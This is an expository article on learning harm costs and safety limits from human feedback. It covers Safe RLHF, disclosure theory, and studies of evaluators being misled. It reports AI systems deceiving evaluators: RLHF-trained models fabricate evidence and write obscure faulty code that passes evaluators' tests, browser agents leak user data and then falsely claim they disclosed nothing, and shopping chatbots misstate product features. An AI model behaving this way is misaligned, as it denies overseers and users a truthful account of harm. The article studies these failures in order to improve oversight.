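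Four small tests compared ordinary RLHF with a version that used the correct B. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three. The paper attributes one of those three to luck, because the feedback was ambiguous. It also suggests combining many judgements from partial views, which are easy to collect, with a few from full views, which are harder to get. This would help in the pipe example because a few confirmed cracks are enough to determine c₁.

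### From a reward to a cost limit

These results are about rewards, but much of the argument also applies to a separate cost. For any policy, the true expected cost equals the expected inferred cost, plus the harm the evaluator misses on average, minus the harm the evaluator wrongly suspects on average. In the pipe example, the operator's true expected cost of 0.1 consists of 0.01 that the evaluator infers and 0.09 that the evaluator misses. A designer who could bound the average missed harm by 0.02 could therefore keep the true expected cost to at most 0.05 by limiting the expected inferred cost to 0.03.

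A version of the two failures also follows from the definitions, assuming that the designer measures reward correctly. If the best policy under the inferred limit earns more than the best policy under the true limit, it must break the true limit, so the evaluator underestimates its harm. If it earns less, the evaluator must have overestimated the harm of the best policy under the true limit and ruled it out. For example, an operator who cannot file reports can run pipes in only half the jobs under an inferred limit of 0.05, and earns 7, although running only the sound pipes would earn 9.4 and harm nobody. The operator also has no reason to choose sound pipes for that half, because the evaluator infers the same harm from either kind.

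An agent that maximises reward always gains by making a better impression on the person judging it. A limit on harm weakens this incentive, because once the agent has met the limit, it gains nothing by looking safer.

The unknown constant c matters much more for a cost limit than for a reward. Adding the same amount to the return of every run doesn't change which policy is best, so comparisons alone are enough to train a reward. But if every run's cost rises by 0.04, a limit of 0.05 allows only 0.01 of the original cost. Comparisons can show which of two answers is more harmful, but not whether either is acceptable.

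### How Safe RLHF learned a cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by collecting absolute labels as well as comparisons. It trained a language model under a cost limit and learned both the reward and the cost from people. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

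The cost model is a neural network that gives a score C(x, y) to answer y to prompt x. For each pair in which the crowdworkers judged y₁ more harmful than y₂, training minimises

−log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ C(x, y₂) )

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term makes the scores follow the ranking. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, which supplies the fixed point that comparisons lack.

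Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to score at most zero. Since they couldn't guarantee this with reinforcement learning, they limited the average score instead, with an adjustable margin d:

E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

A Lagrange multiplier then balanced reward against cost during training, as in the constrained methods described earlier.

Averaging these scores is riskier than averaging a true-state cost, which is never negative, because a very safe answer has a large negative score that can offset a harmful one. With d = 0, a model that scores −5 on half its answers and +5 on the other half meets the limit, although the cost model rates half of them as almost certainly unsafe. The margin d reduces this risk, but the limit still doesn't cap how often answers are harmful.

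Dai and colleagues nevertheless got good results when they trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. They collected new answers and labels in each round, and from the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. The share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful in the evaluation fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately seems to have made the labels more reliable. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 66.5% of the time about safety and 69% about helpfulness, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

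The 2.45% is the rate of harm that crowdworkers perceived. Their judgement is probably close to the truth for an answer that explains how to commit a crime, because the text contains most of the evidence. But an answer that recommends a dangerous drug combination in a reassuring tone may look safe to someone without medical training. The cost model also takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so if two agents give identical reports in response to the same prompt, it assigns both the same cost even if one agent deleted a customer's files along the way. This wasn't a serious gap in the 2023 experiment, which covered single-turn conversations, but it matters for agents that use tools.

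Later work has changed the cost limit more than the harm labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and instead requires the model to meet it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during text generation. It also describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. A stricter limit on the learned cost can prevent safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it can't account for harm that the labellers missed.

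### What silence reveals

Economists reply that the evaluator in the pipe example is naive. If the operator always inspects and can prove when a pipe is sound, a missing report suggests that the pipe is unsound. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can withhold evidence but not fake it.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of pipe, with crack risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.23, and the operator knows which kind each pipe is. If nobody reports, the evaluator puts each pipe's risk at the average, 0.1. Operators with the two safest kinds then benefit from reporting. Once they do, only the other two kinds go unreported, and the average risk of an unreported pipe rises to 0.165. Operators whose pipes have a risk of 0.1 now benefit from reporting too. That leaves only the worst pipes unreported,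 so the evaluator can infer their risk without a report.

A perfect inspection shows whether a pipe is sound. Operators report the sound ones, so an evaluator who understands their incentives infers a cost of 1 whenever a pipe runs without a report. Operators therefore gain nothing by withholding reports, and a limit of 0.05 on the average inferred cost permits only what the same limit on the true-state cost would.

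In a closely related result, *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and updates correctly, no matter what the evaluator can see. As with an agent's own belief, correct estimates match the truth on average, so even an evaluator who saw nothing could calculate the policy's average return. The paper calls these assumptions about the evaluator unrealistic.

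This protects only the average. For example, suppose the operator runs every pipe, sometimes without inspecting it, and reports whenever an inspection shows that the pipe is sound. A missing report may mean that the pipe is cracked or that nobody inspected it.

| How often the operator inspects | Chance of a crack after silence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

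When the operator inspects half the pipes, 55% of jobs have no report. Each of these jobs is judged to have a risk of 0.18, which gives the correct average harm of 0.55 × 0.18 ≈ 0.1. But an operator who has found a crack and not reported it is judged by the same 0.18 risk, so a threshold of 0.2 allows the pipe to run. A missing report is fully informative only if the designer requires inspections and can verify that they took place.

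The inference also fails if the evaluators' judgements are out of date. For example, evaluators might first judge an operator who files reports at random. A missing report then carries no information, and they correctly infer a cost of 0.1. A cost model trained on their judgements learns this figure and keeps using it after the operator has learned to withhold only the bad reports. Dai and colleagues collected fresh labels after each round of training, but this helps only if the evaluators can discover, perhaps from an occasional audit, that the operator's reporting has changed.

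Reporting may also take a lot of work, or the evaluator may not have time to read everything. An agent that changes a thousand files can't describe each change, so the evaluator can't treat every omission as an admission of harm. The operator has a reason to report sound pipes only if doing so lowers the inferred cost enough to matter. An operator who never reports already meets an average limit of 0.1, and so has no such reason under that limit.

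The most serious failure occurs when the agent can make false reports. Disclosure theory relies on evidence that a pipe is sound being unavailable when the pipe is cracked, but an agent can give an unsupported assurance in either case. *AgentTell* (2026) measured such assurances from agents that use a web browser on someone's behalf. These agents can reveal private facts by what they click on. For example, opening a help page for a particular subscription plan reveals which plan the user has. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which user data leaked this way, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. This happened with all six underlying models.

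A user who takes the final message at face value will infer no harm in a third of the sessions where harm occurred, whether or not the agent meant to conceal it. That figure doesn't measure deliberate concealment, since an agent may not realise that a click reveals anything. It doesn't measure omission either, because the remaining sessions could include both admissions and silence.

### Evaluators with limited time

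An evaluator can have access to all the evidence and still see only part of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the second, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The 35 evaluators for the first task and ten for the second judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

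Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the question task, one trained on general user preferences and one on judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in a benchmark. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
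|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate after training. The last column covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

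When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect. The programming result is less certain because it is based on ten people and is barely statistically significant. The models were also small and from 2023, so the effects may differ in size in current systems.

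The experiment measured errors, not harm, but the last column corresponds to missed harm under a cost limit. In theory, evaluators who know how an agent behaves can correct for that behavior. The evaluators in this experiment didn't know which model they were judging, and they made more mistakes when the model changed.

### Judging after the consequences

A different remedy is to wait until the evaluator can see what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot knows the features of three products, while the shopper has to ask. If the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends, a false claim that a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for the rating.

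Another language model played both shopper and judge during training. When it gave ratings immediately, satisfaction rose over training while the shopper's true utility fell below zero. When it gave ratings after the outcome, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, questioned one of two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating. Participants gave a second rating after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, zero for not buying, and at most 1, for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

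| Chatbot trained on | First rating, out of 5 | Second rating, out of 5 | True utility | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so no one could have told from them that one of the chatbots was doing harm. The second ratings revealed the harm because they came after the purchase, when raters could see that the chatbot had misstated whether the product met the requirement. A slow leak may never become visible in this way.

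Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the agent told the evaluator. They are right, but a safety limit requires more than that. If a simulator makes every pipe leak with probability 0.1, regardless of what the operator found, the average charge for running a cracked pipe is 0.1 with or without a report, so the operator has no reason to hide the crack but also no reason to avoid running the pipe. To charge the full cost of 1, the simulation has to include the fact that this particular pipe is cracked.
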